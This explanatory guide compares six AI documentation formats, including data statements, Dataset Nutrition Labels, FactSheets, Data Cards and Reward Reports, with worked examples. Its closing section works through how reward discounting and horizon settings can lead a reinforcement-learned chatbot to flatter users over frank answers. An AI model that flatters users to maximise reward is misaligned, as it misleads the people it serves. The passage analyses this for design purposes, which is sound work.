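# Data statements, nutrition labels, FactSheets, Data Cards and Reward Reports: how to document AI datasets, services and learning systems

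## What the six proposals document, and how to choose among them

A documentation proposal is a published template or procedure for describing an AI dataset, model, service or system in a standard way. Researchers published several between 2018 and 2022, and this section covers six: data statements, the Dataset Nutrition Label, FactSheets, a dataset accountability framework, Data Cards and Reward Reports. Some describe data, while others describe a finished service or a system that keeps changing after release. All six are meant to give users some of what the builders already know.

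That knowledge is often missing. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, and developers commonly take the examples from someone else's collection, or rent a ready-made AI service and never see the data. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, write that people use, share and reuse datasets while seeing little of the deliberation behind them. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, say that biased data can affect a whole system, as a bad capacitor affects a whole circuit. They cite three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 33% of the time on darker-skinned women.

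The first proposals were reacting to how little people wrote down about their data, and two measurements, both now dated, give an idea of the problem. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018), which proposed a standard description for the datasets behind language software, cites surveys of one conference in 2009 and another in 2015. In those surveys, 33 to 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, and the unnamed language always appeared to be English. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) reports an anonymous online survey of people working with data. In it, 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model, and 59% relied mainly on experience and self-teaching. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had a small reach and leaned towards American and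 European companies, so the percentages are a rough indication at best.

### Datasheets and model cards

The six proposals appeared alongside or after two better-known templates, which came out at about the same time. One is the datasheet, a question-and-answer document about how a dataset was made and what it is for. Gebru and colleagues took the name from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They sorted their questions into seven groups, from the motive for creating the data to its maintenance.

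A model card is a report of one or two pages on what a trained model is for and how well it works for different groups. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) call for test results for each group separately and for combinations such as age with race, and a list of uses that the model does not suit. Model cards and datasheets remain current advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends both, and would bar any training dataset without a datasheet from an organisation's registry.

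### The six proposals

Bender, a linguist, and Friedman, of the information school, developed data statements at the University of Washington. A data statement describes a language dataset, focusing on whose language it contains and who labelled it. The idea comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers report standard facts about the people they studied. A doctor who reads a drug trial can then judge whether the result applies to a particular patient. Bender and Friedman want developers to be able to judge whether software built on one community's language will work for another's.

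Holland and colleagues, a group with ties to the MIT Media Lab and Harvard, modeled their Dataset Nutrition Label on American food labels. It summarizes a dataset in a single view and is built from separate modules, some of which software can compute. As a precedent, they cite a Food Marketing Institute study from five years after Congress made food labels compulsory, which found that about a third of consumers had stopped buying a food because of what they read on its label. No law requires the dataset label, though.

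FactSheets are IBM's proposal, first posted in 2018 and published in a journal the year after. A FactSheet is a declaration by the supplier of an AI service about the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and history. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) modelled the format on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that a product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. They chose to describe the service instead of the data or the model because the customer's developers only deal with the service, which may combine many models, and because safe components can still add up to an unsafe whole.

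The dataset accountability framework from Hutchinson and colleagues at Google consists of five documents, one for each stage of building and maintaining a dataset. It is based on the software development lifecycle, in which programmers write down requirements, designs, implementation notes, test results and maintenance plans. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that datasets should be documented the same way because other people build on them, as they do on any infrastructure.

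A Data Card, also from Google, is a structured summary of a dataset for readers with different jobs and levels of expertise. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) spent 24 months developing the format through human-centred design, which means developing a product together with the people who will use it, and wrote cards with 12 teams.

Reward Reports, the latest of the six, start from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a score from a rule called the reward function, and adjusts to score higher. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a regularly updated document on what a learning system optimises and how that changes after release. They thought a new model card at each update would not be enough, because a card leaves out why the designers chose their method, what they expected of it, and what evidence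 would prove them wrong.

| Proposal | What it describes | Who writes it | Who reads it | When | Updates | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A language dataset | The dataset's makers; a short form by anyone publishing results with it | Researchers, developers, people deploying a system | While the makers build the dataset; afterwards for old ones | No set schedule | Written by hand |
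| Dataset Nutrition Label | A dataset (the prototype takes tables only) | Anyone | Data specialists choosing a dataset | Once the data exists, before model building | Possible; a change history is an idea for later versions | Statistics and plots automatic; origin and description by hand |
| FactSheet | An AI service, possibly several models together | The supplier | The customer, usually a developer | While the supplier builds the service | New version at every change | Nearly all, in IBM's vision |
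| Dataset accountability framework | The making and upkeep of a dataset | A named owner for each stage | Reviewers, auditors, later maintainers and users | Before, during and after collection | Yes, as the cycle repeats | Some of the tests |
| Data Card | A dataset of any kind | The producers, each field going to the best-placed person | People who use or assess the dataset, expert or not | Alongside the dataset | Yes, over the dataset's life | Figures and charts, but not reasons |
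| Reward Report | A learning system in use | The designer or the organisation deploying it | Engineers, users, affected groups, regulators | Before release and at intervals after it | Yes, with a log of changes | Written by hand |

The widest disagreement is over automation. Gebru and colleagues rule it out for datasheets because they want the writing to make dataset creators think about what they are doing, and perhaps change it. Arnold and colleagues expect a FactSheet to be laborious and hope that software will eventually fill in nearly all of it. Pushkarna and colleagues would automate statistics, where a computer is more accurate than a person, but they found that readers strongly objected to automating any field that contains an assumption or a rationale. This middle position seems the most workable, since a program can count the missing rows in a table but usually can't determine why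 somebody removed them.

### What they share, and how they fit together

The six proposals rely on self-reporting. In most cases, the people who built the dataset, service or system also write the document. The Dataset Nutrition Label is a partial exception, as anyone with access to the data can make one. None of the proposals requires the builders to write the document or an outsider to check it. Arnold and colleagues say that FactSheets should be voluntary at first, with outside certification perhaps following for the highest-stakes uses.

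None of the researchers presents their template as final. Bender and Friedman call theirs a starting point, IBM's group wants to "begin the conversation", and Pushkarna and colleagues concede that no single template suits every dataset. A producer may therefore adapt the questions, though this makes documents somewhat harder to compare.

The templates mostly document context, the facts that shaped the data but, in the words of Pushkarna and colleagues, "cannot be inferred from the dataset directly". For example, a file of tweets does not contain the instructions given to the annotators, the people who labeled them. The automatic modules of the Dataset Nutrition Label are an exception, since they compute what an analyst could work out from the data. Even there, a person has to supply the provenance, meaning where the data came from and what happened to it along the way.

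Documentation can also state what its producer does not know. One of Bender and Friedman's sample data statements, for a collection of hateful tweets, records that no direct information exists on the speakers' gender or income. They argue that such an entry tells a reader more than omitting it would. The FactSheet template accepts "N/A" for a question that does not apply and "Proprietary" for a fact that the supplier will not disclose, but neither means that the supplier does not know. Participants in Google's studies of Data Cards wanted to know whether a producer was withholding a fact as proprietary or simply did not have it. A good document makes this distinction, because a buyer can negotiate for access to a withheld fact but has to run tests if the producer does not have it.

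The documents can also include or cite one another. The FactSheet template has an entry for whether each training dataset comes with a datasheet or data statement, which the supplier should attach. If there is none, the supplier answers the datasheet's questions directly. If a service contains parts from other companies, its FactSheet should ideally include theirs. Gilbert and colleagues direct the writer of a Reward Report to datasheets for the test data and to model cards for test results on fixed data. Mitchell and colleagues suggest accompanying a model card with a datasheet, a Dataset Nutrition Label, a data statement or a FactSheet. An organisation can therefore describe its data once and cite that description in the documents for everything it builds with the data. This works only as well as the weakest of the linked documents, and some may be missing. In IBM's own sample FactSheet,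 for an invented fingerprint-matching service, the test dataset has no datasheet.

### A worked example: DiseaseAlert

Bender and Friedman imagine a case that shows what can go wrong. A university hospital in the American Upper Midwest builds DiseaseAlert, a system that scans tweets for early signs of infectious disease. It works well, and the university releases it as open source. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, installs it with the university's help and runs it on local tweets. The system then prompts doctors to order unnecessary tests and misses real local trends. After a long search, the developers trace the problem to a third-party component that identifies each tweet's language. Its makers had trained it only on highly edited US and UK English, so it classed most of the relevant Abuja tweets as "not English", and the system discarded them at the first step.

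A data statement for that component's training data would have shown the fault most directly. The template has entries for the variety of English and for whether the text is edited or spontaneous, so the Abuja hospital's IT staff could have seen before launch that the data was very different from their own tweets, and asked for a different or retrained component. This assumes that the third party wrote a statement, that the university passed it on, and that someone in Abuja read it. Bender and Friedman invented the case to argue for data statements, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of that is.

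A Data Card on the same training data could also have included the warning, in language a hospital manager might follow. But its general template covers every kind of dataset and has no standard theme for language variety, so the warning would have depended largely on the writer thinking to mention it. The Dataset Nutrition Label would probably not have revealed the problem, because its prototype handles tables, not running text. Its intended readers are also specialists comparing datasets, whereas the university's developers had picked up a finished component.

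The accountability framework would have helped earliest, and it would have helped different people than the other proposals would have. If the component's makers had written down who would use their data and for what, a reviewer could have asked about Nigerian English or tweets before collection began. The university could also have tested the existing data against its own requirements. The hospital would have learned about either check only if somebody published the record.

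Of these documents, the hospital would have been most likely to receive a FactSheet, since it covers the whole product. IBM had cloud services in mind, so applying it to open-source software is a slight stretch. The template covers where the supplier tested the service and how it should perform on data unlike the training data. Even if the university knew nothing about the third-party component, it knew that it had tried DiseaseAlert only on Midwestern tweets. An honest entry saying so would have given the staff in Abuja a reason to run a trial first.

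A Reward Report would have become useful last. Gilbert and colleagues intend it for fixed systems that reach new populations as well as systems that keep learning, and it includes events that should trigger a review. If the university had made the share of discarded tweets one of those triggers, its engineers might have found the fault within days of the launch instead of after a long investigation, though doctors would already have been relying on the system. A model card, which is not one of the six proposals, could also have helped because the faulty part was a trained model. Accuracy figures for each variety of English would have exposed the fault if the model's makers had thought to test Nigerian English.

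The choice of format should depend on the decision the document has to serve. This means working out who can still prevent the mistake and what that person will have received by then, and including the facts about the data in that material. For DiseaseAlert, that person was on the IT staff in Abuja and had the system's documentation before launch, so the suitable choice is a FactSheet with a data statement attached for every component.

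A team that publishes a language dataset should write a data statement, and one that compares many tables will get more from Dataset Nutrition Labels. Data Cards suit a large organisation where lawyers and product managers have a say over data alongside engineers. A team needs the accountability framework if an auditor may later want to know why it built a dataset as it did, because only records made during development can show the reasons. A system that retrains on its users' behaviour needs a Reward Report, whatever other documentation it has.

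A buyer of a general-purpose model, the kind that powers chatbots, usually wants its results across many tests in one place, and none of these proposals covers that need. *EvalCards* (2025) finds that existing documents, including FactSheets, do not fully meet it. A FactSheet falls short because it describes a service, which may combine several models. Such a buyer should ask for a separate evaluation report.

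## Describing a dataset for the people who will use it

Data statements, Dataset Nutrition Labels and Data Cards all describe a dataset to people who did not build it, but writing them takes quite different work. A data statement is mostly prose about people and their language. The first Nutrition Label relied heavily on charts that software could draw, and a Data Card is a grid of short answers. The data statement and Nutrition Label formats have since been revised, largely because of lessons from practitioners.

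### Writing a data statement

Bender and Friedman divided their 2018 schema, or list of entries, into nine parts:

1. Curation rationale: which texts the dataset includes, and why its makers selected them.
2. Language variety: a standard code such as en-US, plus a description in prose, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto, California.
3. Speaker demographic: age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, the number of speakers and any disordered speech. "Speaker" includes people who write.
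4. Annotator demographic: much the same facts about the annotators and those who wrote their guidelines, plus any relevant training.
5. Speech situation: the time and place, the intended audience, and whether the language is spoken or written, edited or spontaneous.
6. Text characteristics: genre and topic.
7. Recording quality, for audio and video.
8. Other: anything relevant that the rest of the schema misses.
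9. Provenance appendix: the data statements of any older datasets that went into this one.

The demographic parts usually take the most effort. Speakers' demographics matter because pronunciation, word choice and grammar vary with age, class and background, and software learns the patterns in its training data. Bender and Friedman cite studies in which speech recognisers, and programs that label words as nouns or verbs, worked better for people who resembled those in the training data. Annotators' backgrounds matter too, because annotators decide what counts as a right answer. A label such as "sexist" is the annotator's judgement, and a model trained on enough of these labels will learn to reproduce it.

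The full statement, or long form, belongs in the paper that introduces the dataset and in the documentation of any system built with it. Anyone who later publishes results using the data writes a short form of 60 to 100 words that cites the long one.

Bender and Friedman's sample data statement for a dataset of hateful tweets shows how much a reader can learn from the long form. The dataset consists of labels for about 19,000 tweets published between 2013 and 2015. Its makers searched for contentious terms, some taken from feminist Facebook groups, and collected the timelines of people who used them often. The annotators included 1,065 crowdworkers, for whom only the country of residence is known, and 16 experts chosen for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism combines with racism and other disadvantages. Thirteen of the experts were women, 11 were white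 Europeans, and only one was a native English speaker. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*, and the racist tweets were mostly about Islam.

A developer who wants to filter hate speech on another platform can draw several conclusions from this statement. The filter will probably be weaker on racism aimed at groups other than Muslims. It may also treat any mention of the cooking show as sexist, especially since the show's initials were one of the search terms. The experts, most of them native speakers of Danish, may have misread some Australian sarcasm, so it would be sensible to have Australians relabel a sample. Because the makers searched for hate speech, the dataset can't show how common hate speech was on Twitter. The statement doesn't prove that any of these problems is serious, but the developer can use it to decide what to test.

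The sample short form would be much less helpful. In about 70 words, it covers the size of the dataset, where the tweets came from and the two groups of annotators, but it omits the television show, the focus on Islam and the dates. There was room for at least the show and the focus on Islam. A writer with 100 words should use some of them to describe whatever is most unusual about the data.

Privacy limits how much detail a statement can include. If a dataset has three annotators and the statement lists each one's age, ethnicity and native language, their colleagues can easily identify them. Bender and Friedman let each project decide how much to disclose, but suggest asking people for permission to publish these details and giving ranges instead of exact values. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) give the current instructions for writers in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets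 with Data Statements*. They recommend describing the dataset's speakers as a group and never using software to guess gender from names. They prefer an estimate from a study of the wider population, such as a survey of Wikipedia editors, if nobody asked the speakers themselves.

These facts are much easier to collect early. Bender and Friedman's other sample statement covers 49 video interviews with staff of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda. It lists their native languages as unknown, although the research team met the interviewees face to face and could have asked.

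### How the data statement changed

The schema has been revised twice. The first revision followed an online workshop in May 2020. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes the workshop in detail. Over three days, 38 practitioners from 16 countries drafted statements for 29 datasets. They worked in small groups, where one person asked the schema's questions and another answered them for the dataset. The organisers found that answers to an outsider's questions had about the right level of detail, and the current guide still recommends such an interview.

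Several of the changes came from watching people misuse the form. Participants put introductory material in the curation rationale because it came first, so Version 2 opens with a header and an executive summary. They also used the recording quality entry to report faulty text scanning, unreliable downloads and dead links. The organisers thought these were worth knowing, so they widened the entry into "capture quality". Participants also asked for parts on preprocessing, limitations, metadata, ethical review and technical terms. Version 2 merges speech situation and text characteristics, and has 15 parts in total. McMillan-Major and colleagues then compared it with datasheets, question by question, and expanded five of the descriptions but added no parts.

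The workshop is decent evidence that people outside the original team can write a data statement. Nearly all the participants were there as makers of datasets, so it doesn't show that anyone can use one. McMillan-Major and colleagues list as open questions how readable the statements are for non-technical people and whether they reduce bias.

Version 3, published in 2024, has 17 parts. The new ones cover distribution (who may obtain the data and on what terms) and maintenance (who corrects errors and handles requests to remove data). This version grew out of McMillan-Major's (2023) dissertation, *Language Dataset Documentation Design*, which drew on work with Deaf and Indigenous communities. "Speaker" became "language user", which includes people who sign. Writers should now take demographic categories from the community concerned and publish the statement in the dataset's own language as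 well as more widely used ones. McMillan-Major and Bender warn that blurring faces in sign-language video can remove part of the language, so restricting access to the video may protect the people in it better.

The guide also covers text produced by an algorithm. For a wholly synthetic dataset, it calls for the demographics of the people whose language was used to train the generator, if available. Someone who generates a dataset with a commercial chatbot can rarely find this out, so the entry will usually have to be "unknown".

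A team starting a dataset now should use Version 3, because its questions also work as a plan for collecting the data. For an old dataset with few surviving records, the nine original parts may be enough.

### Building a Dataset Nutrition Label

Holland and colleagues built their 2018 prototype from seven modules. Someone making a label picks the modules that suit the dataset, though the metadata module is required.

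| Module | Contents | Manual effort | Exposure of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File details, licence, share of missing cells, short description | High | Low |
| Provenance | Source, contacts, version history | High | Low |
| Variables | A description of each column | High | Medium |
| Statistics | Basic figures for each column, such as its most frequent entry | Low | Medium |
| Pair plots | Charts comparing any two columns | Low | High |
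| Probabilistic model | Artificial data from a statistical model of the dataset | Medium | High |
| Ground truth correlations | Comparison with an outside dataset that the maker trusts | Medium | High |

The first three modules need a person who knows the data. Statistics and pair plots are nearly automatic, and the last two modules need a person to decide what to model or compare. Holland and colleagues hoped that a label might one day be used in place of a dataset too confidential to release. Their ratings suggest this will be difficult, because the modules that require the least writing reveal more of the data.

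They tested the prototype on Dollars for Docs, the newsroom ProPublica's database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. The pair plots showed higher spending in California and New York, which would probably prompt an analyst to adjust for population. The ground truth module then compared payments with 2010 census data by zip code, using the Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Payments had a slight positive correlation with the white share of a zip code's population and a slight negative one with how rural it was. Spending per person showed similar trends.

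These correlations are little more than a reason to look further, because they describe zip codes rather than individual doctors or patients. But they show an analyst that a model trained on the payments could learn something about race from location, even though the payment records don't include race.

Holland and colleagues acknowledge the prototype's limits. They tested it only on tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. A flawed "ground truth" dataset could make the comparison module's results useless or even harmful. The census figures, for example, were already three years old when the first payments were made. The label can also miss proxies, which are columns that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. Zip code is a well-known proxy for race, but there are many others, and software may not recognise even a zip code if the column has an unusual name.

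The second generation of the label dropped most of its distinctive features. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners usually had a particular use in mind and wanted to know about problems relevant to it, rather than browse general information. The new label therefore asks readers to choose a use case and a type of prediction, and displays alerts for that combination. Each alert's colour shows whether there is a known way to reduce the problem. Many of the background questions come from datasheets. The team replaced the computed modules with written answers, but intended to bring the modules back later. It also went beyond tabular data and was preparing labels for two collections of melanoma images.

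This probably makes the label more useful to someone choosing data. But an alert appears only if the label's makers thought of the use in question, and a reader could take the absence of alerts as approval. Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss harmful uses, and that a label may lose relevance as the data changes.

The Data Nutrition Project, the team behind the label, again designed the third generation for a data scientist looking for a dataset for a particular purpose. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* lists four panes: information about the label, metadata, a matrix of use cases, and inference risks. Statistics no longer have their own pane. Badges show at a glance, for example, whether the data has had an ethical review.

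### Filling in a Data Card

The basic unit of a Data Card is the block, which has a title, a question and a space for the answer. Blocks on one topic form a row that gets more detailed from left to right, so a lawyer can read only the left-hand column and an engineer can read further across.

For each row, Pushkarna and colleagues ask about the same topic at three levels, which they call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. Their example is sensitive human attributes. The telescope question is whether the dataset contains any, and producers select them from a list that includes race, religion and disability. The periscope question is whether the producers collected each selected attribute deliberately or whether someone could infer it from the data. The microscope question is why the producers included it and how that might affect use of the dataset. Producers found telescopes the easiest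 to answer, but the answers have limited use. Microscopes were the hardest because producers had to explain decisions they had never put into words, but these answers helped both producers and readers assess risks.

The template covers 31 themes, from funding and access to labelling methods and known skews. Pushkarna and colleagues surveyed 191 people at Google and found that the themes that mattered most varied with the reader's job and the type of data. For topics that the template handles poorly, they offer a checklist called OFTEn: origins, factuals (counts and other basic facts), transformations, experience (what happened when people used the data) and n=1 (a single example). To document consent, for example, a producer works through the list by stating who set the terms, how many records came with consent, what changes to the data the terms allow and who may use the data, then providing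 a sample consent form.

The first reviewers of Data Cards made vague comments that producers could do little with. So Pushkarna and colleagues had reviewers rate each card from "poor" to "outstanding" on five dimensions: accountability, usefulness to the reader, quality, consequences of use, and risks with recommendations. Reviewers also had to give evidence for each rating and suggest an improvement, and their feedback became more practical.

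The best case for Data Cards comes from a Google dataset for testing whether software detects people equally well across groups. Annotators drew boxes around people in photographs and labelled each person's perceived gender and age. The published card lists 454,331 boxes on 100,000 images. Pushkarna and colleagues describe 100,000 boxes on 30,000 images, which are roughly the boxes that the team added to an existing collection.

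About 40% of the perceived ages were "unknown", and internal reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. Their questions led the producers to the explanation that many of the boxes were tiny, so the producers added a section on box size, with charts. It shows that 48.5% of the boxes with both labels unknown cover less than 1% of the image, compared with 17.2% of those with both labels known. Readers can now see, as they could not from the 40% figure alone, that the dataset is a poor guide to how software treats distant people of different ages.

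The same card gives few details about the annotators. It describes them as paid workers in India, recruited through vendors, though it also notes that norms of gender expression vary between cultures. A data statement would have included their ages, genders and backgrounds, which seem relevant when the label is one person's impression of another.

Pushkarna and colleagues worked on 22 cards and describe their evidence as "qualitative and anecdotal". They helped write the cards in both of their case studies, which took place within one company. The cases show convincingly that asking questions about a card can improve it, and sometimes the dataset too. The case studies don't show how often this happens, or whether the models built afterwards were better.

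### What the documents cost and how they go wrong

Bender and Friedman estimate that a data statement takes no more than two to three hours to write once the writer has the information. The second Data Card case, a translation dataset made from Wikipedia biographies, took about 20 hours to document. This comparison makes the data statement look quicker than it is, because the estimate comes from two examples by the format's inventors, excludes the time spent collecting the facts, and predates the parts added in later versions. The Wikipedia team also used the card to rethink its choices, including how to define gender from the text of a biography, and the redesign added further time to the project. Neither paper on the Nutrition Label gives a figure for writing time.

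Copying is a common way to save those hours. Producers at Google often started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template. This left them with copied answers that were wrong for the new data, and any error in the first card spread to its copies. Some also deleted blocks that seemed irrelevant, and later writers could not recover them. Bender and Friedman had imagined a related problem, in which a professional association requires data statements and some researchers stop making new datasets because they can reuse an old one and copy its statement. An organisation can reduce the damage by making the blank template easier to find than the finished cards and by having reviewers ask where each answer came from.

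Producers also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, which gives a reader no reason to investigate. Templates should offer "unknown" as a separate choice, with room for a reason. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams got better at expressing uncertainty after writing several cards, so a team's first card deserves a closer review.

A third problem in both Data Card case studies was that the teams wrote the card after finishing the dataset. This made the work feel like an extra burden, and good suggestions came too late to act on easily. The Wikipedia team noticed that some of the comments on its card were about the dataset itself and would have helped more at the design stage.

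Automation would reduce the work of documentation, but some Data Card readers objected to automated rationales. McMillan-Major and colleagues go further and want data statements written by hand, because automation distances writers from their data. They make an exception for standard language codes, which would let a program find the languages that no dataset covers. The Nutrition Label began with software producing as much as possible, but its second generation included written answers, which brought it closer to the Data Card readers' view.

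Copying a card also does less harm if software recalculates the counts and charts for every dataset and version, because the figures will then be correct. The copied explanations could still be wrong, so reviewers should start with those.

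## Recording how datasets, services and learning systems are built and changed

Late documentation limited what the Data Card teams could change. Three of the other proposals are meant to avoid this by having people keep records while they work. The dataset accountability framework covers a dataset from the first request for data to its retirement, a FactSheet accumulates test results for an AI service, and a Reward Report tracks what a learning system optimises after release.

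### Five documents for one dataset

Hutchinson and colleagues give each of their five documents an owner and a set of questions to answer.

| Document | Main questions | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Does anyone need this data, and for what? What properties must it have? | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer |
| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? If not, how will the team meet the requirements, and with what trade-offs? | Design owner, subject expert, reviewer |
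| Implementation diary | How did the team carry out the design, and why that way? What went differently from the plan? | Implementation owner, people who create and label the data |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Is it safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester |
| Maintenance plan | How will the team find and fix errors and outdated data? | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data |

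Hutchinson and colleagues use a programming example to distinguish requirements, design and implementation. "The function must return a sorted list" is a requirement. Choosing bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, is a design decision. The smaller choices a programmer makes while writing the code, such as how to store the list, are part of implementation.

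Suppose a clinic needs speech recordings to test dictation software. "Older patients must be well represented" is a requirement, and recruiting them through care homes is a design decision. Re-recording everyone whose hearing aid whistled is an implementation decision. The clinic could not have planned for it, and someone will later need it explained. Hutchinson and colleagues warn against choosing a method, such as recruiting through care homes, before deciding what is needed. They also warn of stakeholders who adjust their requirements to fit a dataset they already have.

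Teams use the requirements specification template to record who they consulted, how they resolved conflicting needs and what nobody should use the data for. The template ends with a sign-off grid and a change log. The design template has a table for comparing the planned dataset with existing ones, and a place to name datasets that people should not combine with it. Its writers should also consider which questions they would dread from a reviewer. Like comments in computer code, the diary should concentrate on why a team did something, since digital records usually show what it did. A team can write the diary inside the labelling software, or use an issue tracker that blocks each decision until somebody has justified it.

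Requirements testing checks the finished dataset against the specification, ideally with a plain pass or fail. Suppose the clinic required at least 10% of recordings to come from people over 70. If 164 of its 2,000 recordings do, that is 8.2%, and the dataset fails. Adding 40 recordings of people over 70 would bring the total to 204 out of 2,040, exactly 10%, and the dataset would pass.

The clinic could also get a pass by lowering the requirement to 8%. That may be legitimate, since Hutchinson and colleagues expect teams to rethink some requirements after seeing test results, but the change log would record who lowered it and when. The dataset could also pass despite a problem that nobody anticipated when writing the requirement. For example, if 150 of the 204 recordings come from one care home, most of the speakers may share a regional accent.

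Adversarial testing is used to look for such problems. The tester acts as an attacker and looks for ways the data could cause harm, such as privacy leaks, stereotypes or use by malicious outsiders. In the clinic's case, the tester might notice the single care home, or hear a patient state her full name. The testing template has space for both kinds of test. It also has space for requirements that nobody tested, with the reason, and these are probably the best place for a reader with little time to start.

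The maintenance plan covers correcting errors, keeping the dataset valid as the world changes and preventing future problems. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team shouldn't create a dataset if it can neither maintain it nor accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained. They cite ImageNet, a large image collection from the late 2000s, some of whose problems nobody identified until 2019. A team that finds problems after sharing a dataset can't fully recall it, because it can't delete every copy.

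Hutchinson and colleagues base their case on an analogy with software engineering. They don't report a trial of the five documents, and they call for more research on what such documentation costs and saves. The analogy is good for datasets that many teams will reuse for years, but weaker for a dataset that one team will use once, which may need only a dated page of requirements and a test report.

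The documents also cover only the first of three phases of accountability, in which the builders share information with a forum they answer to, such as a review board or a regulator. In the second phase the forum discusses the information and may ask for more, and in the third it imposes consequences. Hutchinson and colleagues call the information necessary but not sufficient. The clinic's 8.2% figure has no effect unless someone with the authority to stop the release reads the testing report. An organisation that adopts the framework should decide, before the first test, who will receive reports of failures and what that person may do about them.

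### FactSheets and the supplier's declaration

FactSheets rely less on an internal review board because their readers are customers who can refuse to buy. Like other supplier's declarations of conformity, FactSheets are usually based on the supplier's own tests, whereas certification involves an independent body. American consumer law lets manufacturers vouch for many products themselves but requires an approved laboratory to test children's products.

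A service that turns speech in one language into speech in another may contain separate models for recognition, translation and speech synthesis, so Arnold and colleagues document it as a whole. They also see a gap in expertise, since data scientists build most of these services and ordinary software developers use them. The questions fall into five groups:

- Statement of purpose: what the service does, who it is for and where customers have used it.
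- Basic performance: the test data, methods and results, and whether outsiders can repeat the tests.
- Safety: possible harm, consent, fairness, explanations, and how the service copes with data unlike its training data.
- Security: possible attacks and abuse, unsuitable uses, and the plan for a breach.
- Lineage: the training data and the history of the models, in case an auditor needs to investigate.

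The supplier may add results to a FactSheet but never remove them, so it can't drop an embarrassing result once a better one comes in. Any change to the service requires a new version of the document. The ban on removing results doesn't cover tests that the supplier never ran or never entered. Arnold and colleagues also see a danger in letting suppliers choose their own measures and test conditions, and want standard ones instead.

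A careful buyer can learn a lot from the sample FactSheet for an invented fingerprint service, which opens a door by checking a fingerprint against a stored one. Its equal error rate is 3.7%, which means that, at the setting where the two error rates are equal, it accepts 3.7% of impostors and rejects 3.7% of legitimate users. At a call centre where 1,000 employees each scan a finger once a day, it would turn away about 37 of them daily. At a setting strict enough to stop every impostor in the test, the service rejected 12.4% of legitimate attempts, which would be about 124 employees a day at the same call centre. Buyers should first ask which setting they will get, because the supplier doesn't state it.

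The buyer should then look at who took part in the tests. The supplier tried the service on its own employees and other office workers in the building, and reports no systematic differences between groups. In the same document, it says that fingerprint matching works less well for people with a history of manual labour or frequent cuts on their hands. The fairness test therefore left out people already known to have trouble. A call centre might accept this, but a building firm should run its own trial first, especially since the supplier offers no redress to anyone the service wrongly rejects.

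The supplier's answers have other gaps. It lists a public fingerprint collection from 2002 as both training and test data. It says it tested on a held-out part, but a buyer should confirm that no test prints were used in training, because overlap would make 3.7% too optimistic. When asked about consent for the training data, the supplier answered that it relied on the original collectors' quality checks and did no further due diligence. It names six performance measures but gives results for only five, omitting the rejection rate when the service accepts one impostor in 1,000, a setting a bank might well want. The supplier also plans to shut the service down at once after a suspected security breach and restore it after site visits, so anyone buying it for door locks should ask whether the doors would stay open or shut in the meantime.

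The example makes a persuasive case for the format, but IBM's researchers wrote it, and their invented supplier is unusually frank. A real supplier could answer "Proprietary" more often. Arnold and colleagues still want FactSheets to be voluntary at first, because suppliers and customers need time to agree on the contents, and compulsory outside checks on immature requirements could stifle a young industry. They expect competition to drive much of the adoption, as buyers come to prefer services with FactSheets. They also mention the objection that self-regulation should not stand in the way of legislation.

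The objection seems stronger for some harms than for others. A buyer who will lose money on a bad service has a reason to demand a FactSheet and can write its figures into the contract. But the person locked out of work because of worn fingertips isn't the buyer, and the supplier may never face market pressure to protect that person. A voluntary period makes sense for settling the questions, but it is a poor reason to delay legal protection for people who have no say in the purchase.

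The original FactSheets proposal gives little guidance on how to organise the writing. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM addressed this in a 2020 paper, *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*.

### What a Reward Report tracks

A FactSheet gets a new version when the supplier changes the service. A Reward Report also has to explain why the designers changed what the system is trying to achieve, so it starts from the reward. In reinforcement learning, the system tries to maximise a total over time:

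r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H

Each r is the reward at one step, and H, the planning horizon, is the last step counted. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and a lower value makes later rewards count for less.

The discount factor γ and the horizon can determine whether a chatbot learns to flatter its users. Suppose a flattering answer earns a reward of 1 now and nothing in the next two turns, while a frank answer earns nothing now and 0.8 in each of the next two. With γ at 0.5, the frank answer is worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is less than the flattering answer's 1. With γ at 0.9, the frank answer is worth 0.72 + 0.648, or about 1.37, which is more. If the horizon ends after the first turn, the flattering answer is worth more whatever γ is. Designers may choose these settings without considering their effect on flattery.

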